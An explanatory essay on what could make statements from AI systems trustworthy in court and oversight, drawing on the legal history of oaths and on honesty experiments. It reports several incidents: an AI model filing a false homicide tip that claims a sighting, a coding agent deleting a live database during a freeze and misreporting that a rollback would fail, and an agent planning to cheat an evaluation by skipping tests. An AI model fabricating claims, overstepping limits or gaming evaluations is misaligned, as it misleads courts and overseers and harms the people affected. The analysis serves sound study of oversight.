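# What could make testimony from AI systems trustworthy in court and in oversight

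## What counts as testimony from an AI system

A statement from an AI system counts as testimony when people's only reason to accept it is that the system produced it. For example, a program compares a suspect's DNA with a mixture from a crime scene and reports a match, or a software agent works unattended overnight and reports that every test passed. A judge or safety reviewer then has to decide whether to rely on the report, often without being able to see how it was produced. This problem is older than today's systems. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the evidence scholar Andrea Roth, recounts that American courts were dealing with blood tests and a device called the Drunk-O-Meter by the 1940s. The newer difficulty is that machines now produce fluent sentences, including some about themselves.

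### Witnesses and machines

Philosophers define testimony by what the speaker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it as a speaker's telling or asserting something, where asserting means putting something forward as true. Lawyers reach a similar idea by considering the listener. Roth contrasts a witness with a bloodstained knife. Once someone has shown that the knife came from the defendant's purse, jurors can look at it and draw their own conclusions. With a witness, they can reason faultlessly and still reach a false conclusion because the source did not deserve belief.

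How people use a statement matters as much as its wording. If a lawyer offers the words "it's cold out here" only to show that an accident victim was conscious, nobody needs to trust the victim about the weather. The same holds for machines. An email program that carries a person's accusation is a conduit for that person's claim. A device that copies DNA for later analysis is a tool and makes no claim. Some cases are harder to classify, such as automatic transcription, which passes on a person's words but can garble a heavy accent.

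Suppose a witness testifies that the van that hit a cyclist was blue. She may be lying. She may have seen a grey van under blue shop lights, or seen the van correctly and later confused it with another. Or she may remember it correctly but use "blue" for a colour the jurors would call green. Human testimony therefore carries four classic risks: insincerity, faulty perception, faulty memory and ambiguity. The official notes to the US federal rules, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), list perception, memory and narration, and treat sincerity as an aspect of all three. They also name the traditional safeguards of the oath, the witness's presence in the room and cross-examination. The rule against hearsay (statements made outside the hearing and offered as true) exists largely to enforce these safeguards.

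Roth disagrees with some courts' conclusion that machines avoid the risks of human testimony altogether. A breath tester cannot feel shame or forget what it measured, but Roth argues that a machine's statement can still mislead people who cannot examine how the machine works. She calls the ways this can happen black box dangers, and her list of them parallels the list of human risks.

- **False by design.** Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A falsehood of this kind does not need a dishonest programmer, since a system that learns can arrive at deception as a means to its goal.
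- **Inarticulate.** Roth imagines IBM's Watson system reporting that a dead person "most likely" had some condition. Jurors would not know whether that meant 55% or 95%.
- **Analytically unsound.** A coding mistake in DNA software changed the match statistics in several criminal cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten.

Roth argues against treating the programmer as the real speaker behind a machine's output, because designing a machine to observe an event is not the same as observing it. She cites a federal appeals court's point that technicians who ran a blood sample through a gas chromatograph could say what data the machine had printed, but could not say independently whether the blood contained drugs. Programmers of learning systems often cannot predict the output. Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral supervisor, who bears some responsibility for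 the expert's opinion but is not its author.

The other objection is that machines do not think, so it makes no sense to call them credible or not. Roth leaves the metaphysics aside and asks whether testing a machine's credibility makes verdicts more accurate. That seems the right question for anyone who has to decide something based on a machine's statement.

### How a language model comes to make a statement

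Roth wrote mainly about instruments and special-purpose programs, but most of the difficult statements now come from language models. These models generate text piece by piece, at each step picking a plausible continuation of the text so far. Developers train them first on an enormous body of human writing, then on feedback about their answers and how well they perform tasks. The feedback can reinforce the wrong behavior because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes, users may reward answers that agree with them over correct ones.

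Human writing contains many eyewitness accounts, and a model can produce one without having witnessed anything. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 landed on a web page about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide and filled in the police tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page contained no description of the perpetrator. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and found it in their records marked as spam. Asking whether the witness saw clearly or remembered well would not identify what was wrong with this tip, because the model had no sighting to remember.

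What a trained model writes depends on its prompt, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any documents or results the surrounding software adds. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that works autonomously towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser and deciding its steps in a loop. The software adds each tool result to the prompt, so a stranger who plants instructions in a web page or email the agent reads can change both what the agent does and what it later reports.

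Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Ezell and colleagues describe a case reported by OpenAI researchers, in which the chain of thought of one of the company's agents plainly showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite the researchers' finding that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide the bad behaviour. The chain of thought is therefore worth obtaining for an investigator, but it is still output from the system under investigation.

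A language model is also an unusual witness because the model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. Some products store notes and insert them into later prompts, but then the model is reading notes, as a newcomer to the case could. An engineer who opens a new session on Tuesday to ask about Monday's work is questioning a system that has either Monday's log or no record of that work. Roth could leave memory off her list because instruments do not forget, but a list for language models has to include it.

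A developer also runs one model as many copies at once, which makes it unclear who the witness is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of that conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware running it. *The Artificial Self* finds several coherent places to draw the line, including the single instance, the model and the persona. Investigators don't have to settle this question to investigate an incident, but a careful one will want to identify both the model version and the conversation. The version matters because a track record belongs to the model, since tests on one copy provide some evidence about the others. The conversation matters because only the original thread had the event in its context.

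### Findings, records and self-reports

Statements from AI systems fall into three kinds, and a check that works well on one can be useless on another.

An AI system's finding about the world, such as that a scan shows a tumour or that a mixture contains a person's DNA, resembles an expert's opinion. Its reliability depends on whether the method works and whether it had the right inputs. In a New York murder case, People v. Hillary, two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same DNA sample and reached opposite conclusions about whether the defendant had contributed to it. Roth, who describes the case on a Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast, says that one company blamed the other's program, and the other blamed the parameters and assumptions used in the analysis. She worries about what would have happened if nobody had heard of the second result. Trusting such findings requires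 testing the system on samples with known answers, disclosing its assumptions and, where possible, comparing its results with those of a second system that does not share them.

Records of events are the logs that software keeps as an agent runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* counts any record generated by using the system as a log, including prompts, tool calls, timestamps and error codes. Logs are checked for completeness and tampering. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, recommends saving an agent's entire run, including its reasoning, and a full copy of any memory the agent can rewrite. A complete record is useful because manipulated text may be in an agent's context only briefly and be gone by the time anyone looks.

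A reader can misinterpret a log by treating all its entries alike. An entry showing that a delete command ran at 02:14 comes from ordinary software. A line below it reading "backup verified" may be text the model wrote, in which case it proves only that the model made that claim, not that the backup was verified.

That line would be a self-report, a statement by a model about its own actions, reasons, knowledge or internal states. Some self-reports are easy to check against a log. When no outside record exists, it matters whether the model has introspective access, meaning that it can report an internal state by drawing on the state itself rather than by guessing.

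All of this can turn up in one conversation. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes what the agent told him afterwards. It admitted running unauthorised commands and gave panic as an explanation. A log could confirm the commands but not the panic. The agent also made a claim about the software rather than itself, telling Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data. Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. The confession sounded frank, but that was no guide to whether the rollback claim was right. It is safer to sort and check a reply sentence by sentence than to believe or disbelieve the whole.

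### Honesty and accuracy

Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer about the rollback or lacked the correct information. Making up the answer would be a failure of honesty, which is saying what one believes, while lacking the information would be a failure of accuracy, which is saying what is true. A witness can be honest but mistaken, or can know the truth and lie about it.

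Applying this distinction to a model requires an account of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The model lies when its statement differs from that belief and is meant to make someone think the statement is true. It is inaccurate when the belief itself is false. The researchers wrote 1,500 test cases, each with a prompt that gave the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to draft a press statement for an employer with an awkward fact to hide. They also asked the same question neutrally several times and compared the answers.

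In a study of models from early 2025, no leading model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The scores are now out of date, but accuracy and honesty remain separate qualities, so a system's record of correct answers is not enough to show that it will be honest when it has a reason to mislead.

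The measure relies on the neutral answer being sincere, so it would not detect a model that deceived consistently. It also does not count evasion as lying, so a model that dodges every hard question gets a perfect honesty score, even though a jury would be unlikely to trust a witness who did the same.

### The deleted-records case

Suppose a company uses a software agent to move its customer database to a new system, and the agent deletes customer records during the migration. When an engineer asks why, the agent replies that a work ticket in the company's task-tracking system authorised the deletion.

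In its reply, the agent claims that the ticket exists, that the ticket's terms cover these records, and that it deleted the records because of the ticket. Anyone with access to the tracking system can check the first two claims without trusting the agent. The third is a self-report about a reason, which is much harder to check.

If a customer sues, the court will focus on one past event and who is responsible for it. The judge would want to know what the company is offering the reply to prove. The reply need not be true if the company offers it only to show what its agent reported and when. If the company offers it as proof of authorisation, it raises every danger on Roth's list. The court would then want to know which model produced the reply, what prompt and documents that model was given, and whether the customer's lawyers can question the same system. It would also want the ticket itself,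 and once that is in evidence, the agent's description of it adds little.

A safety reviewer wants to know why the deletion happened and whether it will happen again. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In this case, the developer's standing instructions might have told the agent to clear out old data, an outsider might have planted a command in the ticket, or the agent might have misread a ticket about test records. The reviewer should also consider mundane causes. In an incident that Fortune reported in March 2026, an AI agent erased a website's live systems because a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. To determine the cause, Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators obtain the activity logs, documentation of the system and access to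 it, and details of the agent's tools.

A reviewer may need to look well beyond the day of the incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) identified two recurring tendencies in models that had taken harmful actions on the real internet. The models disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a task. Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period as well as from within it. This makes sense if the question is about a tendency, because one episode can hardly establish one.

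A genuine ticket could do much to settle the lawsuit but leave the reviewer's question open. If the log shows that the agent opened the ticket before it deleted anything, its explanation is at least possible. If the agent first opened the ticket after the engineer's question, it found its justification after deleting the records. A reviewer should count that as a serious fault even if the agent described the ticket accurately.

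## What oaths did for courts and what took over their work

The agent in the deleted-records case gave its explanation without promising to tell the truth. A human employee giving the same explanation in court would first have to swear or affirm. Whether the missing promise matters depends on what an oath does, which has changed a great deal over eight centuries. Medieval courts could treat an oath as proof in itself. Modern courts still require one but rely mainly on other people and rules to catch false statements.

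### When the oath was the proof

In medieval England, a man sued for a debt could defeat the claim by swearing that he did not owe it, if enough neighbours swore with him. Legal historians call this compurgation, or oath-helping. Abraham and White explain in *The Transformation of the Civil Trial* that one party swore that his or her account was true, and others then swore to the truth of that oath. The helpers did not need to have witnessed the transaction, and nobody cross-examined them. The court decided the case by counting oaths rather than weighing evidence. Parliament abolished the procedure only in 1833.

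This made sense to people who believed that God punished false swearing. They thought a debtor who lied to keep his money would lose his soul, and that his neighbours were risking theirs on his behalf. Courts also used ordeals by water, fire or battle to obtain God's judgment on criminal charges. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part in ordeals, and English courts turned to juries and sworn testimony. Early jurors were often neighbours who knew something about the events. As the population grew and spread out, jurors knew less and had to depend on sworn witnesses.

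The belief behind the oath lasted much longer than trial by ordeal. As late as 1828, a judge in the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Atwood v. Welton* defined an oath as an appeal to God and "an imprecation of divine vengeance" if the testimony was false, which made it a conditional curse that the witness pronounced on himself. The curse could affect his testimony as long as he believed God would carry it out, whether or not God did. English judges eventually treated this distinction between belief and actual punishment as important.

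### Keeping sworn witnesses from contradicting each other

Relying on sworn witnesses created a problem that oath-helping had avoided, because two witnesses could swear to opposite things. This should not happen if the oath really compelled people to tell the truth. The legal historian George Fisher argues in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector* that English criminal courts arranged their trials to make such conflicts rare. Until the mid-sixteenth century, only the prosecution could present witnesses. Defendants in serious cases could later call their own, but those witnesses could not swear until about 1700. Defendants themselves could not testify under oath until the second half of the nineteenth century. A jury torn between a sworn accusation and an unsworn denial could prefer the sworn one.

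Civil courts instead refused to hear the parties at all, and from the seventeenth century they also refused anyone else with a stake in the result. Jeffrey Gilbert, who wrote the leading eighteenth-century treatise on evidence, explained that the law excluded such people "to prevent their sliding into Perjury". When two sworn witnesses still contradicted each other, jurors were told in Bethel's Case (1681) to call one of them mistaken before calling either a liar.

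As a result, courts lost the testimony of the people who knew most. Suppose a careless driver ran his cart into someone's coach. Under the rule as the American scholar Simon Greenleaf set it out in 1842, the coach's owner could not testify, and his coachman could do so only if the owner first released him from any claim. If no bystander had seen the collision, the owner might have no case to bring. Even a financial interest of a few shillings disqualified a witness, yet someone who felt bound in honour to help one side could testify, and the jury decided how much weight to give the testimony.

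Abraham and White conclude from these rules that civil trials before about 1850 aimed less at establishing what had happened than at settling disputes in a way that respected God and the social order. This is hard to confirm because, as Abraham and White acknowledge, historians have almost no records of what witnesses said in those trials beyond the notes of one English judge. Fisher makes the more modest claim that public confidence in verdicts rested on the oath, so courts had to protect its reputation. That is enough to explain the same rules without assuming that anyone was indifferent to the truth.

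### Whose God, and whose conscience

Edward Coke, the leading English lawyer of the early seventeenth century, defined an oath as something a Christian swore. His definition excluded two groups whose evidence a trading country needed.

Quakers were Christians who read the biblical instruction to "swear not at all" as a ban on every oath. The Quakers Act 1695, in force from May 1696, let them make a solemn affirmation instead. The affirmation still mentioned God, as "the Witnesse of the Truth of what I say", but did not ask him to punish anyone. The legal threat remained, because a false affirmation carried the same penalties as perjury. Parliament did not trust the arrangement completely, and did not let Quakers give evidence by affirmation in criminal cases until 1828.

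The other group was not Christian. In *Omychund v Barker*, an Indian merchant sued the estate of an Englishman. The merchant's witnesses were Hindus who had sworn in India according to their own religion, and the defence objected that they could not take a valid oath. The court admitted their evidence in February 1745. The merchant's lawyers had stressed the needs of commerce, and one of the judges, Chief Baron Parker, agreed that turning such witnesses away would destroy trade as well as justice. In *Shaw v. Moore* (1856), a judge of the North Carolina Supreme Court still credited the "extension of commerce" with opening the courts to people of other faiths.

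Chief Justice Willes reasoned that it would be absurd to make a man swear a Christian oath he did not believe in, so the man had to swear "according to his own notion of an oath". On this view, an oath works because the person who takes it believes in it. The judges did not need to believe that a Hindu ceremony had any effect in heaven, as long as the witness did.

Willes followed the theory only partway. He still required belief in a god who would punish false swearing, which kept unbelievers from testifying, and he told juries that they could give a non-Christian's evidence less credit than a Christian's. American judges then argued for decades over whether the punishment had to come after death or could come in this life. The question became urgent when some Protestants stopped believing in hell, because a strict court could now bar a respectable churchgoer from testifying. By the middle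 of the nineteenth century, no state required belief in hell, and nearly half the states let atheists testify.

### Bentham and the right to affirm

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the ceremony of swearing an oath was a mistake. The full title of his *Swear not at all* (1817) refers to its "needlessness and mischievousness" and cites Parliament's own practice as evidence. The House of Commons regularly questioned witnesses without swearing them in, and its members did not seem to think they learned less as a result.

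Bentham also attacked the theology behind oaths. He argued that if God punishes lies, he will punish unsworn ones too, so the oath adds nothing. If God punishes a lie more severely because a magistrate has recited certain words over the liar, then the magistrate is giving orders to God. Bentham thought this was absurd and that no Christian could be comfortable with it.

His other objection came from experience. According to a description on the website of the bookseller Better World Books, the University of Oxford had barbers, cooks and errand boys swear to obey statutes written in Latin, which they could not read, and nobody kept the oath. Bentham objected more to this kind of oath, a promise about future conduct, than to the oaths of witnesses. He accepted that testimony needed a formal sanction but objected to the religious ceremony. His position was therefore close to what the Quakers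 already had, a plain declaration with a penalty for lying.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described a further defect in excluding unbelievers. The rule let atheists testify if they were willing to lie about their disbelief and take the oath, but excluded those who had shown their honesty by admitting they did not believe, even though this damaged their reputations.

Parliament gave way in two steps. An 1869 Act let a witness affirm if the judge was satisfied that an oath would not bind the witness's conscience. This helped unbelievers, but they still had to answer a judge's questions about their beliefs. The second step followed a political fight. Charles Bradlaugh, an atheist elected to the Commons in 1880, asked to affirm allegiance instead of swearing it. The House refused, and when he offered to take the oath, it refused that too. Voters in Northampton kept re-electing him,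 and he finally took his seat in 1886.

The Oaths Act 1888, which Bradlaugh steered through Parliament, gave anyone without religious belief the right to affirm wherever the law required an oath. It also provided that an oath remained valid even if the person who took it had no religious belief. That provision ended what was left of the old theory, held by Willes, that an oath bound people because of what they believed.

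### Hearing the people with most to gain

Meanwhile Parliament was lifting the ban on interested witnesses. The Evidence Act 1843 let people testify despite a financial stake in the case or a criminal conviction, but still barred the parties. From 1846 the new county courts let the parties testify in small claims, which gave reformers a working example. An Act of 1851 extended this right to most civil cases, and the Criminal Evidence Act 1898 let defendants testify under oath in criminal trials generally. In 1848 Connecticut became the first American state to relax its ban.

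Reformers argued that a stake in the outcome is a reason to doubt a witness, but that refusing to hear the witness deprives the court of whatever they know. After the change, however, plaintiffs and defendants routinely swore to contradictory stories, and the oath could not help anyone decide which to believe.

In Fisher's account, the jury took over at this point. Public confidence in verdicts had rested on the oath's supposed power to compel truth, and now rested on the jury's supposed power to spot a lie. Jurors had the traditional safeguards to work with: the oath, the witness's presence and cross-examination. Fisher doubts that these are enough, since there is little evidence that ordinary people do much better than chance at telling truth from lies. He argues that the jury does reliably provide a single answer that hides how the jurors reached it. He calls the jury room a black box,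 and by that description courts relied on one long before Roth applied the phrase to machines.

Courts came to rely on juries to detect lies, but not because anyone had shown that juries could do it. Fisher attributes the largest changes to events outside the legal system. For example, *Witnesses for the State* (Savarese, 2024) notes that the repeal of rules barring Black witnesses came in the wake of Emancipation.

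Cross-examination, the most admired of the jury's tools, also developed late. Lawyers did little of it in early civil trials, according to Abraham and White. By 1904 John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence, was calling it "the greatest legal engine" for discovering truth. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, an article in the Texas Law Review, criticises the confidence that grew from such praise. A lawyer who does not know what to ask gains little from the chance to question a witness. Yet the article argues that once a witness appears in court, that chance alone can be mistaken for a real test of the testimony and can shield errors from later review.

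Perjury law replaced divine punishment with human punishment. In the United States, the crime is still tied to the oath. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *False Declaration Before Grand Jury or Court*, prosecutors must first prove that the defendant testified under oath. Congress loosened this tie in 1976, when it let people sign many written statements "under penalty of perjury" without swearing an oath. The threat of punishment is limited because prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false, not just that it was wrong. English law once made conviction harder still by requiring two witnesses to the falsehood. A witness who lies only about things nobody else saw runs little risk of conviction.

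### Children

The English case of *R v Brasier* (1779) became the standard authority for excluding testimony from young children who did not understand what an oath was, even if they knew exactly what had happened. There was no fixed minimum age, but courts presumed that children under 14 could not testify unless questioning showed that they understood the nature and effect of an oath, which for a long time meant knowing that God punished liars.

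The consequences were worst for crimes against children. In 1888 the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children complained about a case in which a mother accused of beating her son went free because the boy was the only witness and the court would not hear him. The society lobbied for a change, and in 1892 New York passed a law modelled on recent British ones. In criminal cases, a child under 12 who did not understand an oath could testify without one if the judge found the child intelligent enough, but no court could convict on such evidence alone. In a Manhattan rape trial in 1912, an 11-year-old girl gave unsworn evidence that supported the testimony of older girls, and the jury convicted.

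Savarese argues that the old rules declined because courts needed children's evidence. Legislatures had passed many laws to protect children, and prosecutors could not enforce them without children's testimony. Courts admitted it even though doubts about its reliability continued. The usual explanation is that cross-examination made the old rules unnecessary, but lawyers of the period did not think it worked on children. One authority considered it too rough a test for an immature mind, and others warned that it could win the jury's sympathy for the child.

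Other countries have since gone further. England dropped the requirement of supporting evidence for unsworn children in 1988, and since 1999 witnesses under 14 have testified unsworn in its criminal courts. In Canada, since 2006, a child under 14 only has to promise to tell the truth. Nobody may question the child about what a promise means in order to exclude the testimony, which counts as much as sworn testimony.

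Children who may not understand an oath are the closest human precedent for AI systems, whose grasp of one is also in doubt. New York's legislature accepted that an oath could not bind a child who did not understand it, and asked whether the child could give an intelligible account and whether anything else supported it.

### The American federal rules, and a man who preferred honesty

Three of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, show how much of the old system remains. Rule 601 makes every person competent to be a witness unless another rule provides otherwise. Its drafters said this abolished disqualification for religious belief, criminal convictions, and an interest in the case. They also set no minimum mental standard, remarking that a "witness wholly without capacity is difficult to imagine". The one large exception is that state law decides who may testify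 about a civil claim it governs, and some states still restrict testimony by interested people about their dealings with someone who has died.

The United States Code's *Rule 610* (2012) bars lawyers from using a witness's religious beliefs to attack or support the witness's credibility. Willes had invited juries to consider those beliefs when judging credibility. A lawyer may still bring up religion to show bias, for example if the witness belongs to a church that is a party to the case.

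Rule 603 still requires witnesses to swear or affirm before testifying, in a form designed to impress the duty of truthfulness on their conscience. No particular words are necessary. *Oath Requirement*, a section of a treatise on the rules, quotes a court's recollection that English judges had let Chinese witnesses break a saucer and a Parsee tie a rope around his waist. Testimony from a witness who has neither sworn nor affirmed is inadmissible, but if the other side fails to object, it loses the right to complain. Under the rule, the oath is therefore a protection that the parties can forgo, though a medieval court could hardly have seen it that way when it understood the oath as a summons to God.

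The Ninth Circuit considered how far an oath's wording can vary in *United States v. Ward* (1993). Wallace Ward was representing himself at his trial for tax evasion. He believed that honesty was superior to truth, and he wanted to promise to speak with "fully integrated Honesty" instead of to tell the truth. The trial judge insisted on the usual oath. Partway through the trial, Ward offered to take both oaths and the prosecutor did not object, but the judge still refused. Ward did not testify, and the jury convicted him after an hour.

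The appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that Ward's beliefs deserved the protection given to religious ones, and noted that no statute required the traditional words. His extra oath did not weaken the ordinary one, and he believed it imposed a higher duty. The judges contrasted him with the defendant in the earlier case *United States v. Fowler*, who would only say things like "I am a truthful man". Another court had rightly refused to hear Fowler, because he described his character without committing himself to tell the truth in his testimony.

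Judge Poole dissented. He saw Ward's objection as a preference about wording, not a religious belief. He also thought that an oath must include a promise made in the knowledge that lying is punishable, and Ward's formula did not acknowledge this. The second point would have been strong if Ward had insisted on using only his own words, but it is weaker because he had also offered to take the standard oath.

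The majority declined to explain why Ward ranked honesty above truth, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy gives him a better argument than anyone in the case seems to have noticed. Memory and eyesight fail, so a witness can only promise to say what he believes, and perjury law punishes only witnesses who say something they don't believe. The traditional oath therefore binds witnesses to be honest, even though it uses the word "truth".

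An earlier decision of the same court had gone further. The Los Angeles Times' *Alternative to Swearing-in Oath in Court Struck Down* reported that the judges held that a man with religious objections to both oaths and affirmations could testify without either. This removed nearly all the ceremony, but he still had to accept the penalties for perjury and acknowledge that he must state the facts accurately.

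### Experts, and the story that reliability replaced the oath

A sincere witness can still be wrong, and with experts this is the main worry. A chemist who honestly swears to the result of a worthless test will mislead a jury that cannot tell the test is worthless. Cross-examination may not help, since the opposing lawyer may not know either.

American courts therefore began to examine an expert's method before letting the expert testify. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington refused because a scientific technique must first have gained general acceptance in its field, and this one had not. The new test for experts was thus first used to exclude a machine whose results would have replaced the jury's own judgment of credibility. Fisher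 notes that courts still rarely let polygraph operators testify about a witness's pulse.

*Frye* left the decision to scientists in the field, so courts had to exclude a sound method until it was generally accepted and could admit a poor one that already was. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules had displaced the *Frye* test. Judges now had to assess for themselves whether the expert's method was reliable. They could ask whether anyone had tested it, how often it gave wrong answers, whether other scientists had reviewed it, and what standards controlled its use. General acceptance became one factor among several. New York and some other states still follow *Frye*. The federal requirements are now in Rule 702, and a later section covers how they apply to AI output.

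Courts have added a reliability test for expert witnesses without giving up the oath. Ordinary witnesses must still swear or affirm, and no judge tests their reliability before they speak. A bystander with poor eyesight and a grudge can testify about the colour of a van, and the jury decides how much weight to give that testimony. Experts take the oath too, but they must also pass the reliability test. This test, the *Daubert* inquiry, supplements the oath because it deals with faulty methods, which an oath could never have put right.

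Search warrants are one area where an assessment of reliability did replace an oath by the person who knew the facts. To obtain a warrant, American police must support their request by oath or affirmation. In *The Broken Fourth Amendment Oath*, Sacharoff (2022) found that from 1850 to 1960 nearly all federal courts, and most state ones, required the person swearing to have personal knowledge of the facts. In 1960 the Supreme Court let officers swear to what an informant had told them if there was a substantial basis for believing the informant. Sacharoff considers this change a departure from what the Constitution originally required.

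An engineer who swears that the agent blamed a work ticket for the deletion is in the same position as that officer. The engineer's oath covers what the agent wrote. A judge who hears "sworn evidence" about the ticket should not assume the oath also covers whether the ticket authorised the deletion.

None of this shows that swearing an oath makes people more truthful. *A Reconsideration of the Sworn Testimony Requirement*, a 1977 note in the Michigan Law Review, asked whether lawyers' "uncritical confidence" in sworn testimony still made sense after religious oaths had given way to affirmations and almost anyone could testify. Legal history can show why courts kept the requirement, but experiments are needed to test whether it changes what witnesses say.

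### The separate jobs of an oath

The oath used to serve several purposes in one short ceremony. Falade (2024), in *Effect of Oath on Administration of Justice*, describes it as a set of layered commitments: a reminder of the social duty to be truthful, a legal duty backed by the penalty for perjury and, for believers, a religious duty. The oath also marked certain words as serious and kept some people from testifying. Different parts of the legal system now serve these purposes.

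- The supernatural threat has no official successor. Some witnesses still fear divine punishment, but courts do not require the belief, and under Rule 610 lawyers cannot argue that a witness is more credible for holding it.
- The legal penalty comes from the law of perjury. It applies equally to oaths and affirmations, and in the United States to many written statements that people sign without swearing.
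- The appeal to conscience still belongs to the oath or affirmation, and this is the purpose that Rule 603 gives it. For young children in Canada, a promise does the same work.
- Marking serious speech is also still a job for the ceremony, with help from the courtroom setting. It gives witnesses a clear moment after which they know that their words count. In a written declaration, the line about perjury above the signature has this role.
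- Screening out the unfit has moved furthest from the oath. Rule 601 lets in nearly every person and leaves the jury to discount poor witnesses after cross-examination. Judges screen experts by examining their methods. With children, some courts ask whether the child can give an intelligible account, and a few legal systems have also required other evidence to support it.

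## What experiments show about oaths and honesty in people

Researchers test whether an oath makes people more truthful by giving participants a chance to profit from a lie. They have a randomly chosen group swear or promise to be honest first, then compare how much that group lies with how much the others do. On average, people lie less after an oath, but the effect is usually small, and some careful experiments have found none.

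### Signing an oath before a chance to lie

In *Truth-telling under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) used a two-player game in a laboratory in Montpellier. A computer rolled a die and showed the result only to the sender, who reported it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number, and both players' earnings depended on whether it matched the real roll. In one version, a lie that the receiver believed gave the sender one extra point and took five from the receiver. In another version, such a lie gave both players ten extra points.

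A member of staff first offered some senders a form headed "Solemn Oath". Those who signed swore on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Staff explained that signing was optional and did not affect anyone's pay, and about 96% signed. The researchers also used two sets of instructions, a neutral set that only described sending a message and a "loaded" set that called a false message a lie.

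The 240 senders made four decisions each. With neutral instructions, they lied 34.2% of the time without the oath and 30.4% of the time with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With loaded instructions, the oath cut lying by about a third, from 25.4% to 17.1%. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of fifty percent, which matches the fall from 34.2% to 17.1% and so combines the effect of the oath with that of the loaded instructions.

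In that design only one of the four decisions counted towards payment, which may have made lying easier to excuse. The team therefore repeated the game with 224 new senders who each made a single paid decision. The oath reduced lying from 43.9% to 27.3% with neutral instructions, which was barely statistically significant, and from 33.3% to 12.7% with loaded ones.

Overlapping teams have since tried oaths in other settings. The closest to a courtroom is an eyewitness experiment by Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues, *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?* (2026). Participants watched a video and answered questions about it under payment rules that could reward dishonest answers. The oath reduced deception by 39.2%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (20.1 to 59.5), so the real effect could be much smaller or larger. The oath did not impair the performance of people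 who told the truth.

The Montpellier senders may have taken the oath seriously because they signed it in front of another person. *Lying and Shirking Under Oath* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2019) tested an oath on anonymous online workers who reported the results of coin flips. The share of workers who told big lies fell by roughly a quarter under the oath. The oath did not reduce shirking, which here meant reporting results without flipping the coin.

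### Comparing twenty-one wordings

The largest experiment tested 21 oaths in an online game with 21,506 people in the UK and the US (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 under another title). Participants earned small sums by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount as tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could keep more money by reporting less. A control group of 953 people saw no oath.

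On average, people in the control group declared 82.3% of their earnings, and people who saw an oath declared 86.2%. Psychologists would call this a very small effect (d = 0.09, about a tenth of a standard deviation). The share of people who cheated at all fell from 31.3% to about 25%.

Earlier studies had suggested that oaths worked better than this. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 effects that found an average of d = 0.27. It also found signs that successful experiments were more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to as little as 0.14. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven preregistered studies, also found only a small effect.

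Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement over no oath. The most effective was a promise to give honest information specifically about the participant's final income from the sorting task, and 18.5% of the people who saw it cheated. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden was nearly as effective. Swearing "upon my honor", nearly the same formula that the Montpellier senders had signed, had no clear effect, and neither did declaring oneself an honest person or appealing to the trust of fellow citizens.

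None of the 20 other wordings did significantly better than a plain declaration of honesty once the researchers had allowed for the number of comparisons. The experiment therefore did not establish that an oath should be specific rather than solemn, though that is reasonable advice. Intuition is not much help in choosing a wording either, since the researchers who had proposed and selected the oaths tried to predict how they would rank, and their predictions had almost no correlation with the results (0.07).

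### Signing at the top of the form

For several years the best-known finding in this field was that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. It came from a 2012 paper with three studies, including a field experiment at a car insurance company. The idea appealed to governments and businesses because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

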